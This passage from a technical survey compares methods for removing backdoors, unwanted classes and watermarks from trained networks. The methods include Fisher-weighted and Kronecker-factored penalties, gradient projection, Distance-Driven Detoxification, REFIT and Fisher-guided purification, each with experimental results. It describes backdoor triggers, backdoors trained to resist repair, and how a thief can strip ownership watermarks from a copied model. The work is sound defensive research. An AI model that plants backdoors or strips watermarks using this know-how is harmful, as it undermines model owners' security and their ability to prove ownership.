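| A vehicle class of CIFAR-20 | 82.7 / 80.4 | 82.1 / 0.0 | 5.8 / 0.0 | 83.0 / 0.0 |
| Rockets in CIFAR-100 | 76.3 / 80.9 | 72.8 / 0.0 | 1.2 / 0.0 | 74.5 / 0.0 |
| Rockets within a CIFAR-20 class | 82.5 / 79.3 | 81.5 / 10.7 | 5.2 / 0.8 | 82.4 / 2.2 |
| 100 random CIFAR-10 images | 90.7 / 95.3 | 91.5 / 94.1 | 12.7 / 11.9 | 88.7 / 93.6 |

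Fisher forgetting destroyed the network in most of these tests, leaving it at about chance level on both sets, so we can learn little from them about how the method would do with less noise. Dampening removed the two full classes completely while losing at most 1.7 points on the retain data. For the hundred random images, the original model was already about as close to the retrained one as the dampened model was, so that test can't distinguish good forgetting from leaving the model alone.

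Accuracy alone may not reveal traces of the deleted data, so the evaluation also included an attack that guesses from a model's outputs whether an image was in the training set. The attack classified 93.4 per cent of the CIFAR-100 rockets as training images in the original model, 2.2 per cent after dampening and 1.0 per cent after retraining. Dampening took two minutes, nearly all of it spent loading and evaluating the model, compared with half an hour for retraining and eight hours for Fisher forgetting.

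Foster and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ with a search of 50 runs on the rocket and vehicle classes, so the top three rows of the table show classes they had used for tuning. The same settings worked for several other classes but not all. When the method removed the "baby" class of CIFAR-100 from the ResNet-18, accuracy on the retain data dropped from 76.4 to 44.1 per cent. Raising the threshold from 10 to 20 restored it to 73.0 per cent and still removed the class completely. With a vision transformer, a larger network of a different design, accuracy on the "lamp" class fell only from 97.2 to 36.9 per cent, while retraining brought it to zero.

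A fixed threshold can remove too much or too little, so the model's owner has to check each case. The results show that a large ratio can identify weights whose removal disables a class with little loss of performance elsewhere. But the tests didn't compare penalties, so they don't show whether the ratio makes a better penalty than the retained task's sensitivity alone. They also covered only ordinary data that someone wants deleted, although other researchers have since tried dampening on poisoned models.

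### When only forget data are available

Without retain data, a model's owner can compute the denominator of the ratio but not the numerator. Ren, Rammohan and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Machine Unlearning in Speech Emotion Recognition via Forget Set Alone*, using a model that recognises seven emotions in Italian speech. They made it forget between 10 and 100 recordings by training it on those recordings with random wrong labels. To replace the retain data, they generated 20 adversarial examples from each recording, which are copies changed slightly to push the model towards another emotion. They also added an L2 penalty weighted by the Fisher, computed on the forget recordings with the wrong labels.

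This penalty is strongest on the weights that matter most for the new, wrong labels, the opposite of what the ratio would suggest. The later version, *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, uses the inverse square root of the Fisher instead, as described above, so it weights the same kind of score in the opposite direction. Both papers report that the penalty helps overall, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from limiting how far the weights move, regardless of which weights are limited most.

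In the earlier version, Ren and colleagues compared adversarial examples with and without the penalty in eight settings. They measured performance as the share of recordings recognised correctly, averaged over the emotions. The penalty improved performance on unseen speakers in five settings and reduced it in three. The largest gain, from 0.556 to 0.727, came when forgetting 50 recordings, and the largest loss, from 0.384 to 0.331, came when forgetting 100.

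The later version adds tests on IEMOCAP, another collection of emotional speech, with two networks and two ways of forgetting. The penalty improved performance on the test data in seven of the eight comparisons, but in seven of the eight the model also recognised more of the recordings it was supposed to forget. A uniform penalty would probably have both effects too, and neither version tested one.

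Ren and colleagues took their approach from image classification. *Learning to Unlearn* (2023) also combines adversarial examples with an L2 penalty whose weights come from the forget data alone. It reports that the adversarial examples alone preserve much of the model's knowledge and that adding the penalty preserves more, especially when the model has to forget several sets of data one after another.

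Whether weights that matter to the forget data should get a stronger or a weaker penalty depends on how much the retain data rely on the same weights. Ten ordinary recordings probably rely on much the same weights as the thousands that remain, so the Fisher on those ten is a rough estimate of $a_i$, and a stronger penalty on the weights with high values protects the retained task. Triggered images can rely on weights that ordinary images hardly use, which makes a penalty based on the inverse of the Fisher more plausible for backdoors. If the owner doesn't know how the two sensitivities are related, the best guess is that all $a_i$ are equal, and a uniform penalty is then best under the quadratic model. In the example with $g = (2, 1)$ and equal $a_i$, the uniform penalty causes damage of 0.100, while the inverse square root of the Fisher, which corresponds to $1/|g_i|$, causes 0.105.

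## When the retained task and the targeted behaviour share weights

The overlap between the weights used by the retained task and those used by the backdoor limits how far any penalty can reduce the damage. In the first example of the quadratic model, two weights contributed equally to the removal, $g = (1, 1)$, but moving the first did a hundred times as much damage to the retained task as moving the second by the same amount, $a = (100, 1)$. The best penalty reduced the damage to 0.495. If the retained task needs both weights equally, so that $a = (100, 100)$, the smallest possible damage rises to 25. A uniform penalty already achieves this minimum, so no other choice of strengths can improve on it. The argument for weighting therefore depends on backdoors using at least some weights that matter little for ordinary inputs.

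### How far backdoors and ordinary inputs overlap

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, looked for shared neurons by damaging backdoored image classifiers. They separately ran gradient ascent on ordinary images until the model lost its accuracy on them (clean unlearning), and on triggered images until the backdoor stopped working (poison unlearning). They then added up how far each neuron's weights had moved in each procedure. In the last convolutional layer of networks trained on CIFAR-10, the neurons that changed most in one procedure also tended to change most in the other. They describe this correlation as strong and show it for four attacks.

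If the weights' sensitivities for the retained task and the targeted behaviour are positively correlated, the ratio between them varies less across weights, so a penalty based on that ratio is closer to a uniform one. Suppose each sensitivity typically varies by a factor of 10 from weight to weight. Their ratio then typically varies by a factor of about 26 if the two are unrelated, but only about 2.8 if their logarithms have a correlation of 0.9. Errors in the two estimates need not cancel in the same way, so noise makes up a larger share of the remaining variation.

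A penalty based only on the retained task's sensitivity still varies tenfold. In the earlier example with $g = (10, 1)$ and $a = (100, 1)$, the two sensitivities rise together, but this penalty did only about half the damage of a uniform one. Correlation between them is therefore a stronger objection to the ratio than to weighting in general.

The correlation also may not closely match the quantities in a penalty. A neuron's total movement during a long ascent is different from the sensitivity of one weight at the anchor, and neurons with large weights might change more in any kind of training. Lin and colleagues also found that clean unlearning raised the neurons' activations on triggered images and poison unlearning lowered them, while activations on clean images changed only slightly in both. Their explanation is that strengthening the backdoor's neurons suppresses the normal computation.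 If so, strengthening some of these neurons can harm the retained task even though the task doesn't need them. A penalty on squared distance can't account for this, because it resists strengthening and weakening a neuron equally.

Their defence measures the overlap more directly. It selects the neurons that changed most during clean unlearning, then zeroes the weights that changed most within those neurons in the original model. It then fine-tunes the model on 5 per cent of the clean data, with an extra term that keeps gradients small. Each cell below gives benign accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent. BadNets pastes a small white square into the image, Blended overlays a faint picture, LF adds a low-frequency pattern, and SSBA adds a different hidden pattern to each image.

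| Attack | Backdoored model | After zeroing | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.3 / 95.0 | 80.9 / 0.0 | 90.7 / 1.4 |
| Blended | 93.5 / 99.9 | 82.7 / 0.0 | 91.6 / 2.6 |
| LF | 93.2 / 99.3 | 82.4 / 0.0 | 91.2 / 2.6 |
| SSBA | 92.9 / 97.9 | 83.1 / 0.0 | 91.6 / 1.7 |

Zeroing enough weights to disable the backdoor lowered benign accuracy by 10 to 11 points, so the retained task was using some of those weights. The drop probably overstates how much overlap is unavoidable, because the method picks weights that changed a lot while the model was losing its ordinary abilities. A penalty based on benign sensitivity would tend to limit changes to those same weights, and a selection that avoided them might have lowered benign accuracy less.

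Scoring single weights also worked better than scoring whole neurons. When Lin and colleagues zeroed every weight in the selected neurons instead, benign accuracy was only 70 to 76 per cent by the time the backdoor was gone. Some weights inside a shared neuron evidently matter much less to the backdoor than others. The overlap isn't permanent, since fine-tuning with the extra term brought accuracy back to within 2 points of the original. Fine-tuning without it recovered about as much accuracy but also revived part of the backdoor, with attack success rates of up to 7.6 per cent.

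*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) hypothesises, more optimistically, that for common attacks on large pretrained vision models, a direction in the space of all weights controls the backdoor and nothing else. The owner could then remove the backdoor by subtracting a multiple of that direction. This is compatible with the finding of shared neurons, because two behaviours can use the same weights in different combinations. A penalty that scores each weight separately cannot represent that difference.

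### When the costs of two movements do not add up

Take a unit that adds up two inputs, one responding to wheels and the other to car windows. On ordinary pictures the two inputs are almost always active together. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the movements of the two weights, the damage to the retained task could be

$$R = \tfrac12\left(d_1^2 + 2 \times 0.99\, d_1 d_2 + d_2^2\right)$$

The two weights each have a curvature of 1, and the interaction between them is 0.99. A diagonal estimate keeps the curvatures and drops the interaction.

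| Movement of the two weights | Actual damage | Diagonal estimate |
|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 1.99 | 1 |
| +1 and −1 | 0.01 | 1 |

Raising both weights makes the unit respond too strongly to every car. If one weight goes up and the other goes down, the changes nearly cancel whenever wheels and windows appear together. The diagonal estimate of the damage is the same in both cases, although raising both weights does 199 times as much damage as moving them in opposite directions.

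The error matters for removal because it can hide a repair that does little damage to the retained task. Suppose the trigger is a patch that activates the wheel input but not the window input. Then $g = (1, 0)$, and removing the backdoor requires moving the first weight by 1. According to the diagonal estimate, this causes unavoidable damage of 0.5. But moving the second weight by −0.99 compensates on ordinary cars and lowers the actual damage to 0.01. So a backdoor can be removed with little damage even when the retained task depends on the same weight, provided that another weight can make up for the change.

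A retain term allows this compensation because it measures the loss with all the weights in their new positions. The diagonal penalty discourages this compensation because it penalises each weight's movement separately, and the best repair requires the second weight to move. With a retain term of strength 1 and the removal held at $c = 1$, adding a diagonal penalty of strength 1 raises the damage from 0.01 to 0.13, and a strength of 10 raises it to 0.41. Both curvatures are 1, so the diagonal penalty here is the same as the uniform one.

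*Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026) reports interactions of this kind in four language models with 350 million to 7 billion weights. Compressing strongly coupled layers together caused more damage than the total from compressing each one alone. After some layers were corrupted, fine-tuning the layers most strongly coupled to them recovered the most performance, as we would expect from the example with compensating weights. Compression is a cruder change than fine-tuning, so the effect may not be the same size in fine-tuning.

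In a 2024 study of language models, Boyi Wei and colleagues found that freezing the weights important to a behaviour does not necessarily preserve it, because changes in other weights can override them. A large penalty on every important weight therefore does not guarantee that the model can still do the retained task.

### Penalties that include interactions

The full matrix of interactions is far too large to store, but Kronecker-factored curvature keeps many of them at moderate cost. For the weights of one layer, it approximates the penalty by

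$$\tfrac12 \sum_{j,k,j',k'} Q_{jj'}\, H_{kk'}\, d_{jk}\, d_{j'k'}$$

where $d_{jk}$ is the movement of the weight from input $j$ to output $k$. The matrix $Q$ records how strongly each pair of inputs is active together, on average over the data. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to pairs of outputs. In the wheel-and-window example, there is one output with $H = 1$, and the 0.99 is the entry of $Q$ for the two inputs.

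For a single example, this product gives the exact curvature within a layer of an ordinary feedforward network. Over a whole dataset, it is an approximation, because it multiplies two averages instead of averaging the products. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, so its full matrix has 100 million entries, whereas $Q$ and $H$ together have 20,000. The usual version ignores interactions between layers. *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* adds several such products together with an exact diagonal to include more of the structure, and the method's memory use grows in proportion to the size of the model.

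Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared Kronecker-factored and diagonal penalties in continual learning. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on 50 permuted-MNIST tasks in turn, a much longer sequence than in the experiments described earlier. With each method tuned separately, the Kronecker-factored penalty clearly outperformed the diagonal ones. It kept average accuracy above 90 per cent across all 50 tasks, almost as high as that of a single network trained on all the data together.

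Ritter and colleagues also compared the penalties at strengths of 1, 3 and 100. At all three, the Kronecker-factored penalty gave higher accuracy than the diagonal one on the first task, on the latest task and on average. A difference in overall strength can't easily explain this, because a stronger penalty would help the first task at the expense of the latest. At a strength of 3, the Kronecker-factored penalty did about equally well on old and new tasks, but they found no comparable balance for the diagonal one.

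The best strength was 3, which is far closer to the 1 that the Bayesian derivation gives than the strengths Loke and colleagues used with a diagonal Fisher. This suggests that including interactions between weights makes the penalty a more realistic estimate of the damage, unless the gap only reflects how the two programs scale the Fisher. The experiment concerns learning new tasks in a small network, so it supports the case against the diagonal but doesn't measure how much including interactions would help when removing a behaviour.

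McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, apply the same idea to removal from language models. Their method, K-FADE, moves the weights by

$$d = \eta\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1} g$$

where $g$ is now the gradient of the loss on the forget data, $G$ is the curvature matrix estimated on the retain data, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If $G$ were diagonal with entries $a_i$ and $\lambda$ were zero, each weight would move in proportion to $g_i/a_i$, the best movement in the quadratic model. With the interaction of 0.99, the formula moves the two weights in the ratio 1 to −0.99, so it finds the compensating movement by itself. McKinney and colleagues argue that the diagonal approximations in earlier work on language models are often inaccurate because they leave such interactions out.

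The term $\lambda I$ is a uniform L2 penalty on the movement. McKinney and colleagues need it because $G$ is usually close to singular. Movement in some directions barely raises the measured loss on the retain data, so without a limit the step in those directions would be enormous. A small uniform penalty protects against errors in the estimated curvature there. The size of $\lambda$ matters, since $\lambda = 1$ would again raise the damage to 0.13 in the two-weight example.

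They report that one step of K-FADE improved both forgetting and general ability over earlier methods on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. On ordinary instructions that they had not used to estimate $G$, K-FADE generally changed the model's output probabilities less than other methods did, which suggests that the protection extends beyond the retain data. The results show that a penalty of this kind can work well at scale. But K-FADE also replaces many small training steps with a few large ones, so it is unclear how much of the gain a diagonal version, which ignores interactions, would have kept.

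### Projecting the update instead of penalising it

Gradient projection removes from every update the part that would change the model's outputs on retain data, so it doesn't need to estimate a penalty for each weight. If $v$ is the gradient of one such output, a small weight change $d$ with $v \cdot d = 0$ leaves that output unchanged. For ordinary cars in the example, $v$ is roughly $(1, 1)$. The update that removes the backdoor points along $(1, 0)$, and projection turns it into $(0.5, -0.5)$. Doubling this step achieves the required removal with a damage of 0.01, which is practically the minimum possible.

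Chilkuri and Eliasmith (2022), in *Debugging using Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, used projection to repair a small network that had learned to read handwritten 2s as 3s and 3s as 2s. The faulty network scored 78 per cent on the correctly labelled test set. They computed output gradients on a few hundred training images of the other eight digits, then trained on correctly labelled 2s and 3s, projecting each update away from those gradients. Accuracy rose to 98 per cent, matching a network trained on correct labels from the start.

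They report that a uniform L2 penalty on distance from the starting weights did not work, but they don't give the penalty's strength and say they did not concern themselves with tuning. They also did not try an importance-weighted penalty. The experiment therefore shows that projection can remove an unwanted behaviour, but not how much better projection is than a well-tuned penalty of either kind. Ritter and colleagues measured a gain over diagonal penalties, but this experiment has no comparable measurement.

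The choice of gradients to project against matters. Chilkuri and Eliasmith used the gradients of individual outputs. Other methods use the average gradient of the retained loss, which is close to zero at the anchor and so provides little information about which weight changes are harmful. It becomes useful only once the weights have moved and the retained loss has started to rise.

*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the algebra for this second kind of projection. For a step of size $\eta$ along the projected gradient $g^\perp$, the retained loss changes by about

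$$\tfrac12 \eta^2\, (g^\perp)^\top H_r\, g^\perp$$

where $H_r$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the retained loss. Projection removes the part of the change that is proportional to $\eta$ and leaves the part that depends on curvature. In the quadratic model, all of the damage comes from curvature, so projection against the average gradient is no substitute for a good penalty.

*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) describes a related method for a model that receives several removal requests in turn. The method stores inputs $x$ to each layer from earlier requests and restricts each update $\Delta W$ to the layer's weights so that $\Delta W x = 0$. The layer then gives the same output for those inputs as before, which keeps the earlier removals in place. The protection again holds only for small changes, because the inputs are stored once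 and become out of date as other layers change.

Projection also can't help when every update that would remove the behaviour harms the retained task. *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which the gradients for removal and retention point in exactly opposite directions. The projected update is then zero and the removal stops. The paper's remedy is to allow some conflict before projecting, which means accepting some harm to the retained task, as a penalty also does.

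### When the repair lies far from the anchor

All of these corrections still depend on a good repair lying near the anchor weights. Research on backdoors in image classifiers gives reason to doubt this. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a network containing the Blended backdoor for 100 passes through 5 per cent of the clean CIFAR-10 data, without a distance penalty. The attack success rate fell only from 97.7 to 82.2 per cent, while benign accuracy fell from 93.4 to 92.5 per cent.

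They then examined the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer. Most had hardly changed in overall size, and the gradients were small for all of them. To find out which neurons the backdoor used, they measured how much each one's activation changed when the trigger was present. The gradients were no larger for those neurons than for the others. They argue that clean data produce small gradients because the model already classifies clean images well.

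The lack of a removal term explains this failure more than closeness to the anchor does. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images does not reward weakening the backdoor, so every $g_i$ in the quadratic model is zero. An owner with triggered images can add a removal term that acts directly on the relevant weights. Without those images, a distance penalty would only hold the weights closer to the anchor, when they were already barely moving from it.

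Zhu and colleagues' method, FT-SAM, uses sharpness-aware minimisation to move the weights further. Each update has two steps. The first finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss on clean images as much as possible. The second computes the gradient at the changed weights and uses it to update the original ones. This favours regions where the loss stays low even if the weights change. In the first step, FT-SAM lets each weight change in proportion to its size, because neurons with large weights tended to be the ones the backdoor used.

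Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 2.5 per cent after FT-SAM and 38.8 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Benign accuracy was slightly higher with FT-SAM (92.1 against 91.8 per cent). On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, FT-SAM reduced the attack success rate from 41.8 to 1.2 per cent, but benign accuracy was 3.6 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. FT-SAM combines sharpness-aware minimisation with different treatment of weights according to their size, and these comparisons don't separate the two effects.

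Wei, Liu and Zha (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, go further and reward distance from the starting weights. They first fine-tuned backdoored models on all the available clean data, then tested models along the straight line from the starting weights through the fine-tuned ones. Between the two, the loss on clean images fell, but the backdoor stayed almost as strong for three of the four attacks. When they continued along the line to as much as twice the distance, the attack success rate dropped considerably, with little effect on clean images.

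They explain this with the same kind of approximation that underlies the quadratic penalty. The attacker's training brought the backdoor's loss close to a minimum, so a small change in the weights hardly raises it. The loss increases with the square of the distance the weights move, so moving them twice as far weakens the backdoor four times as much by this measure. A penalty that keeps the weights close to the anchor can therefore protect the backdoor for the same reason it protects the retained task.

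Distance-Driven Detoxification minimises

$$-D(w_s, a_s) + \lambda \max\left(0,\ L_{\text{clean}}(w) - \varepsilon\right)$$

where $w_s$ are the current weights of the network's linear layers, $a_s$ are their starting values, and $D$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between them. The second term is zero until the loss on clean images exceeds a limit $\varepsilon$, which Wei and colleagues set to 0.1. They also fix the overall size of $w_s$, because multiplying all the weights of the last layer by ten would add distance without changing which class scores highest. They restrict the distance to the linear layers to avoid overfitting the few clean images. The table gives averages over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, with 5 per cent of the clean data.

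| Method | Benign accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 91.0 | 96.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.1 | 38.9 |
| FT-SAM | 92.5 | 3.9 |
| Distance-Driven Detoxification | 91.9 | 0.5 |

Both methods remove the targeted behaviour far better than ordinary fine-tuning, at nearly the same benign accuracy, but which of the two is better is less certain. Wei and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on three of the attacks and found that raising it from 1 to 40 increased average benign accuracy from 90.0 to 92.5 per cent and the attack success rate from 0.2 to 9.4 per cent. On the same three attacks, FT-SAM averages 92.6 per cent accuracy with an attack success rate of 5.1 per cent. Interpolating to the same attack success rate gives Distance-Driven Detoxification an accuracy of about 92.5 per cent, so the two are about equal.

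The difference is much clearer when the attacker anticipates the repair. Wei and colleagues trained backdoors to lie in flat regions, where they survive moderate changes to the weights. In the strongest version of this attack with the Blended trigger, the attack success rate was 82.2 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, 91.9 per cent after FT-SAM and 2.7 per cent after Distance-Driven Detoxification. Benign accuracy was between 91.5 and 92.5 per cent each time. Removing such a backdoor seems to require a large change to the weights.

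### What moving away implies for penalties

Maximising distance still limits movement through the loss on clean images, so its success does not refute the idea of penalising movement. Near the anchor, that loss rises by about $\tfrac12\sum_i a_i d_i^2$ if we ignore interactions between weights. This is the importance-weighted penalty from the quadratic model. The only difference is that the method rewards uniform distance instead of penalising it. With $a = (100, 1)$ and an allowed increase of 0.1 in the loss, the first weight alone could move by 0.045 and the second alone by 0.45. Maximising the distance therefore moves the second weight, because changing it affects the retained task less.

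The results thus count against a uniform penalty when the owner has no triggered images, but they are compatible with a weighted one. Moving away from the backdoored weights while keeping the clean loss low disabled the backdoors in all seven attacks. This would not have worked if the backdoors ran entirely through weights that ordinary images need, which suggests that these backdoors have parts the retained task can do without. Chilkuri and Eliasmith obtained a similar result in their small digit network. They moved the weights in random directions, projected to spare the other eight digits. The network stopped systematically confusing 2 and 3 and began to answer at random, while its general performance largely survived.

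Importance scores computed once at the anchor become less accurate over movements this large. Distance-Driven Detoxification avoids that problem by remeasuring the clean loss at every step, which accounts for both large movements and interactions. The number of clean images limits its protection instead. With 1 per cent of the training data instead of 5, benign accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.2 points on the three attacks tested.

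The two approaches could be combined by measuring the clean loss during fine-tuning and using importance scores from a larger dataset to protect abilities that the few available images do not cover. As a related improvement, Wei and colleagues suggest identifying the weights that the backdoor uses and measuring distance mainly in those. This would weight the outward push per parameter, and it would again depend on telling the backdoor's weights apart from the retained task's.

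## Evidence from image models: watermarks, backdoors and concepts

Distance-Driven Detoxification removes backdoors by pushing the weights away from the anchor, whereas a distance penalty pulls them back. Several methods for repairing image models do both. One part of each method moves the weights far enough to remove the targeted behaviour, and an importance-weighted penalty limits the loss of benign accuracy. The case for weighting depends on how much accuracy this penalty preserves at equal removal, and whether a uniform penalty would preserve just as much.

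### Watermark removal with REFIT

REFIT, the method of Chen and colleagues, fine-tunes image classifiers to remove their watermarks. In this setting, a thief has copied a model and wants to stop its owner from proving ownership. The thief has some ordinary training images but doesn't know the watermark. The experiments used ResNet-18 networks with four kinds of watermark: images overlaid with text, unrelated pictures with random labels, training images with wrong labels, and slightly distorted images with their correct labels. Before removal, every model gave the owner's chosen label for all of its watermark images.

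Earlier studies had concluded that fine-tuning on ordinary images leaves watermarks in place. Chen and colleagues suspected that the learning rate had been too low. They started at 0.00001 and doubled the rate every 20 passes through the data. At around 0.001, the rate in one of the earlier studies, the model had hardly changed. The effect became noticeable at about 0.005, and removing the watermark required an even higher rate. A starting rate of 0.05 worked reasonably well in all their settings. So REFIT removes watermarks through large updates and uses the Fisher term for a different purpose.

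REFIT has two ways to limit the damage that large updates do when the thief has few images. The first is the penalty from elastic weight consolidation (EWC), with the Fisher information computed on the thief's own images. The second is to add unlabelled images from elsewhere and have the watermarked model label them. The clearest test of both used ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with very small pictures. The model had learned 500 of the classes, and the unlabelled images came from the other 500. Its average benign accuracy before removal was 59.6 per cent. The table gives the accuracy after removal, averaged over the four watermarks.

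| Share of labelled images available | Fine-tuning alone (%) | With Fisher penalty (%) | With unlabelled images (%) | With both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 50.4 | 52.3 | 54.5 | 55.3 |
| 20 per cent | 53.6 | 55.2 | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| 50 per cent | 58.0 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 58.9 |

With 20 per cent of the labelled images, fine-tuning alone loses about 6 points. The Fisher penalty recovers 1.6 of them and the unlabelled images recover 2.9. Adding the penalty to the unlabelled images recovers another 0.8. With half of the labelled images, the penalty becomes slightly more useful than the unlabelled images. Chen and colleagues suggest that more labelled data give a better estimate of the Fisher. But the penalty's gain fell from 1.8 to 0.6 points as the labelled data increased, and the order changed because the gain from the unlabelled images fell faster.

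The results on CIFAR were similar. With 20 per cent of the labelled images, the penalty raised accuracy by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on CIFAR-100. Unlabelled images from another collection, STL-10, raised it by 0.9 and 2.6 points respectively. Averages can hide large losses in single classes. In one CIFAR-100 model, accuracy on the five weakest classes averaged 39 per cent after fine-tuning alone, 42 per cent with the penalty and 51 per cent with unlabelled images.

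These accuracy gains were not compared at equal levels of watermark removal, because Chen and colleagues report removal only as a pass or a fail. For three of the watermarks, a CIFAR-10 model passes if it gives the owner's label for at most 20 per cent of the watermark images, a level that models without the watermark can reach by accident. If fine-tuning alone left 5 per cent and fine-tuning with the penalty left 18 per cent, both would pass. Since the penalty keeps the weights closer to the anchor, it may well leave more of the watermark in place, which could explain some of the extra accuracy.

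The tuning also favoured the penalty. Chen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest test accuracy after removal, and the version with the penalty had one more setting to tune. The best penalty strengths ranged from 2 to 20,000, depending on the watermark and the dataset. Trying many strengths and keeping the one that does best on the test set will produce a small gain even if the penalty does nothing useful.

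### When a strong penalty becomes a mask

The way REFIT applies the Fisher scores changes what the penalty does at high strengths. The program first divides all scores by the largest, so that they lie between 0 and 1. It then caps each score at $1/(\lambda r)$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty strength and $r$ the learning rate. In one step of gradient descent, the penalty moves a weight back towards its anchor by

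$$r\,\lambda F_i\, d_i$$

When $F_i$ is at the cap, this equals $d_i$, the full distance to the anchor, so the cap prevents the overshoot that very large ratios can cause in an L1 penalty.

The cap also removes part of the weighting when $\lambda$ is large. With $\lambda = 10$ and a learning rate of 0.05, the cap is 2, and no score reaches it. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, which is within the range of the best settings on ImageNet32, the cap is 0.002, so every weight with a score above 0.2 per cent of the largest gets the same penalty strength. Each step returns these weights to their anchors before the gradient moves them again, so they stay within about one gradient step of their starting values. At that setting the penalty works much like a mask that freezes the more important weights and lets the others move.

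Chen and colleagues compare their penalty only with no penalty, not with a uniform one, so their results don't show how much of the gain depends on the scores. On CIFAR-100, a Fisher computed from only 100 sampled images raised accuracy by about 1 point. Either a rough ranking of the weights is good enough, or much of the benefit comes from restraining the weights, however the penalty is distributed among them.

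### Natural gradient fine-tuning

Backdoor repair is a better test, because we can use attack success rates to check whether removal was equal under the different penalties. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2023) repairs CIFAR-10 classifiers by changing only the last layer, which has 5,120 weights. The model's owner has 500 clean images, 1 per cent of the training set, and none containing the trigger. The loss is the ordinary loss on the clean images plus an EWC penalty of strength $\eta$ on the last layer. The method computes the Fisher values $F_i$ once, at the backdoored weights, from clean images only, so that the penalty does not protect the backdoor.

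The loss has no term that rewards removing the backdoor. Here the optimiser removes it. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, so it takes long steps in directions where the model's outputs hardly change. Four backdoors still worked on 94 to 98 per cent of triggered images after ordinary gradient descent on the last layer, but on only 0.4 to 2.6 per cent after natural gradient descent.

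In the two-class example, a weight whose example the model labels correctly with 99 per cent confidence has a gradient of size 0.01 and an empirical Fisher of 0.0001. At a learning rate of 0.01, ordinary gradient descent moves the weight by 0.0001. Natural gradient descent divides by the Fisher and moves it by 1, which is 10,000 times as far. Some of the removal may therefore come from larger updates, as in REFIT. But step size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Adam also enlarges small gradients, and it left attack success rates of 86 to 98 per cent in six attacks. Running ordinary gradient descent for 2,500 passes instead of 100 removed one backdoor almost completely but left three others with success rates above 80 per cent.

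Karim and colleagues then ran natural gradient fine-tuning without the penalty on seven attacks. On average, the attack success rate was 4.7 per cent without the penalty and 4.5 per cent with it. Benign accuracy was 91.5 per cent before the repair, and fell to 86.9 per cent without the penalty and 87.6 per cent with it. The penalty therefore prevented about 0.7 of the 4.7 points of accuracy loss. It raised accuracy in six of the seven attacks and slightly lowered it in the other. The backdoors were removed about equally well with and without the penalty, so a weaker repair cannot explain the gain.

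Natural gradient descent also interferes with the penalty's weighting. The penalty pulls each parameter back with a force $\eta F_i d_i$, which the optimiser multiplies by the inverse of the Fisher matrix. If that matrix were diagonal and had not changed since the start, $F_i$ would cancel, and every parameter would move back by the same fraction of its distance. At the paper's settings of $\eta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.01, that fraction is 0.1 per cent per step. The minimum of the loss would stay where it was, because the optimiser rescales all the other gradients in the same way, but the weighting would no longer affect the pull on each parameter during training. The actual matrix is not diagonal and changes at every step, so the cancellation is only partial, but it still makes the small gain hard to credit to the weighting.

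In their plain fine-tuning baseline, training the whole network on the 500 clean images reduced the attack success rate of the Blended backdoor to 4.8 per cent, with a benign accuracy of 87.6 per cent. When Zhu and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on ten times as many clean images, the attack success rate for the same kind of backdoor was still 82.2 per cent, but benign accuracy was 92.5 per cent. The two studies seem to have struck different balances between removing the backdoor and preserving accuracy, so plain fine-tuning is not a fixed baseline.

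### Fisher Information guided Purification

The successor to this method extends the repair to the whole network. In 2024, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, proposed minimising

$$L_{\text{clean}}(w) + \eta_F \operatorname{Tr}(F) + \frac{\eta_r}{2}\sum_i \bar F_i d_i^2$$

The last term is the same penalty as before, with $\bar F_i$ computed once on clean images at the anchor. The new middle term contains $\operatorname{Tr}(F)$, the sum of the diagonal Fisher values at the current weights. Lowering this sum is meant to move the model to a flatter region of the loss. The reasoning is that a model that has learned both a clean task and a backdoor ends up in a sharper minimum. In one example, the largest curvature was about 20 for a clean model and 616 for one with a backdoor.

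The fast version of the method also restricts which changes are possible. It writes each layer's weight matrix as a sum of fixed patterns, each multiplied by a number called a singular value, and tunes only these numbers. A convolutional layer with 819,200 weights then has only 256 adjustable values. This constraint is much tighter than a penalty and applies with or without one.

The ablation used eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The table gives the averages.

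| Version | Attack success rate (%) | Benign accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.7 | 91.9 |
| Full method | 1.5 | 89.6 |
| Without the clean-data penalty | 1.4 | 86.9 |
| Without the flatness term | 4.6 | 90.0 |
| Full method, tuning all weights | 1.8 | 89.1 |

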